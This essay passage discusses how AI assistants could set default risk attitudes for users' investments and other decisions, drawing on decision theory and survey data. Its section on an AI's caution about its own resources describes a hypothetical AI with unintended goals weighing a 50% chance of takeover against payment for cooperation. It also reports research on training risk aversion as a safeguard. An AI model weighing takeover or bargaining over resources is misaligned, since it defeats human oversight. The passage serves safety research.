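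The investment model partly answers this objection. It gives losses no special moral weight, yet too much risk still harms a risk-averse user more than too little. This supports a default somewhat more cautious than the median user, but not one set for the most cautious user. In the five-user example, that default leaves users worse off on average than one set at either the median or the mean. Buchak's rule also requires someone to decide where reasonable caution ends. If the limit is γ = 10, the default puts 15% into shares, and if it is γ = 15, 10%.

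The cautious option can also be unclear. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone who fears short-term losses may also fear having too little in retirement. A savings account reduces the first risk but can increase the second.

Another objection concerns Buchak's use of the rule to derive a principle for distributing benefits across society. According to *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, extending this approach to uncertain outcomes can lead to choices that go against everyone's preferences. This objection is more relevant to a provider choosing one default for millions of people than to someone choosing for a single stranger, and it doesn't show that we should take more risks with that stranger. In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026) defends one account of taking risks for others, whether or not their risk attitudes are known.

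### Why country defaults recover so little

When people don't differ too much, the average loss is roughly proportional to the variance of γ among those who share a default. Setting a default for each country removes only the variance between country averages, which is 9% of the total in the Global Preference Survey (GPS), or perhaps 15% after correcting for noise.

If γ varies between countries to the same extent, perfect country defaults would reduce an average loss of 0.37% by about 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points. On savings of $100,000, that is roughly $35 to $55 of a $370 annual loss. We don't know whether γ varies that much, because GPS scores can't be converted into γ.

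Real country defaults would do worse than perfect ones, because some countries' rankings, such as the United States', depend on how risk preferences are measured. If paid gambles are a better guide to investing than the GPS, basing country defaults on the GPS would shift the default for American users in the wrong direction.

Countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and health insurance, which should affect how much risk people take. Someone could defend country defaults on this basis, but an AI can use these facts directly. A user's expected pension is more informative than their nationality, and it also differs between people in the same country.

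### Asking first

Whether an AI should adopt the user's attitude to risk depends partly on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent represents its user, for example by arranging meetings in their name, and should take the risks the user would take. A tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer can set its risk attitude, as fund managers do with retirement funds.

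Whether an AI should copy its user's attitude to risk or have a fixed one depends on why people avoid risk. Suppose your financial adviser secretly bets your retirement savings on something very risky and wins. If you avoid risk only to end up with enough money, you have lost nothing. If you also care about not having your savings put at risk, you have lost something even though you are richer. An AI that copies its user's attitude respects both kinds of people, while one with a fixed attitude suits only those who avoid risk for the sake of the outcome.

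There are many options between full user control and a single fixed attitude. A developer can let users adjust a default within limits, give a system different attitudes for investments and restaurant bookings, or offer a short menu. In the five-user example, a menu of three portfolios, designed for γ of 3, 6 and 15, would reduce the average loss from 0.37% to 0.06% if everyone chose the best one for them. So even a rough choice by the user can remove most of the loss.

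But users may choose badly, because their answers about risk are noisy and depend on the question. An AI can help by showing what each option could lead to. Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that after a bad outcome, the AI tell users how likely it was and ask whether they still want the AI to take such risks.

Following the user's answer can also harm other people. Someone who hates being late might want a self-driving car to speed, which would endanger pedestrians. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore support limits on the risk attitudes a system will adopt. They consider limits more controversial when they protect only the user, because these can be paternalistic.

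Developers may become able to build an adjustable risk setting into the model itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model so that users can choose its degree of risk aversion without retraining it. They studied the risk that the model produces harmful text, so the method would need separate tests on financial decisions.

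An AI that asks users about their risk preferences still needs a default for those who won't answer. The mean of γ, with extreme estimates limited, is a reasonable starting point. It is more cautious than the typical user, as Buchak's argument recommends, but doesn't treat everyone as the most cautious person in the population.

### An AI's caution about its own resources

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to be risk averse for a different reason. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk averse about the money, computing power and other resources they could gain for themselves. Suppose an AI has developed goals that its makers didn't intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it is risk neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive than attempting a takeover.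 A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small but more likely gain.

The proposal's main example gives the AI a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar, whatever its wealth. This AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving about $394 to a 50% chance of taking over.

Developers can only train this caution on small stakes, so it has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the stakes were astronomically high, the model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked examples with low stakes. Other methods achieved 39% to 52%. The researchers conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough for a reliable safeguard.

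An AI that applied this caution to a user's savings would give very bad advice. With an absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar and the returns assumed above, the best amount to hold in shares is about 154 dollars, whether the user has 1,000 dollars or a million. An even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing would be worth about 69 dollars.

Forethought argues that developers can make an AI cautious about its own resources without making it equally cautious on its user's behalf. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. A cautious AI could likewise receive payments that reward it for taking the risks its user wants.

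However, the separation may not happen by itself. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) trained four open models to behave like a risk-averse character described in writing. The two models from Google's Gemma family were also more cautious in financial decisions for another user, though the effect was weaker. All four models also came to prefer short-term rewards more strongly, which could also be a problem when advising on retirement savings. A provider that trains this safeguard into its models should test their financial advice before and after.

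### Where a single default matters most

A wrong default does the most damage when the user can't undo the decision. Someone who notices after a year that their portfolio is too cautious has lost perhaps 0.5% and can change it, but a user who has bought an annuity they can't cancel may bear the cost for life. The cautious choice often keeps options open, though a job offer that the user declines may never return. An AI therefore has much more reason to insist that the user state their risk preference before an irreversible decision.

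The default also matters more when many users don't state a risk preference. A provider should then base it on those users, who may differ from the ones who do. If confident investors usually state a preference and cautious beginners don't, a default based on all users will be too bold for most of the people who receive it.

A single default exposes many people to the same error. If 10 million silent users each have 50,000 dollars and lose an average of 0.37% a year, together they lose about 1.9 billion dollars a year. Human advisers make errors too, and their clients may lose just as much on average, but some advisers may be too cautious while others are too bold. If everyone follows the same overly bold default, they all suffer unusually large losses in the same crash.

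AI agents' decisions can also change the market. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few models may make choices that millions of people used to make separately, and they cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by automated trading. If many AI agents take more risk than most people want, they could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to keep up. But a provider that finds such an error can correct it for every user with one update, which nobody can do for thousands of independent advisers.
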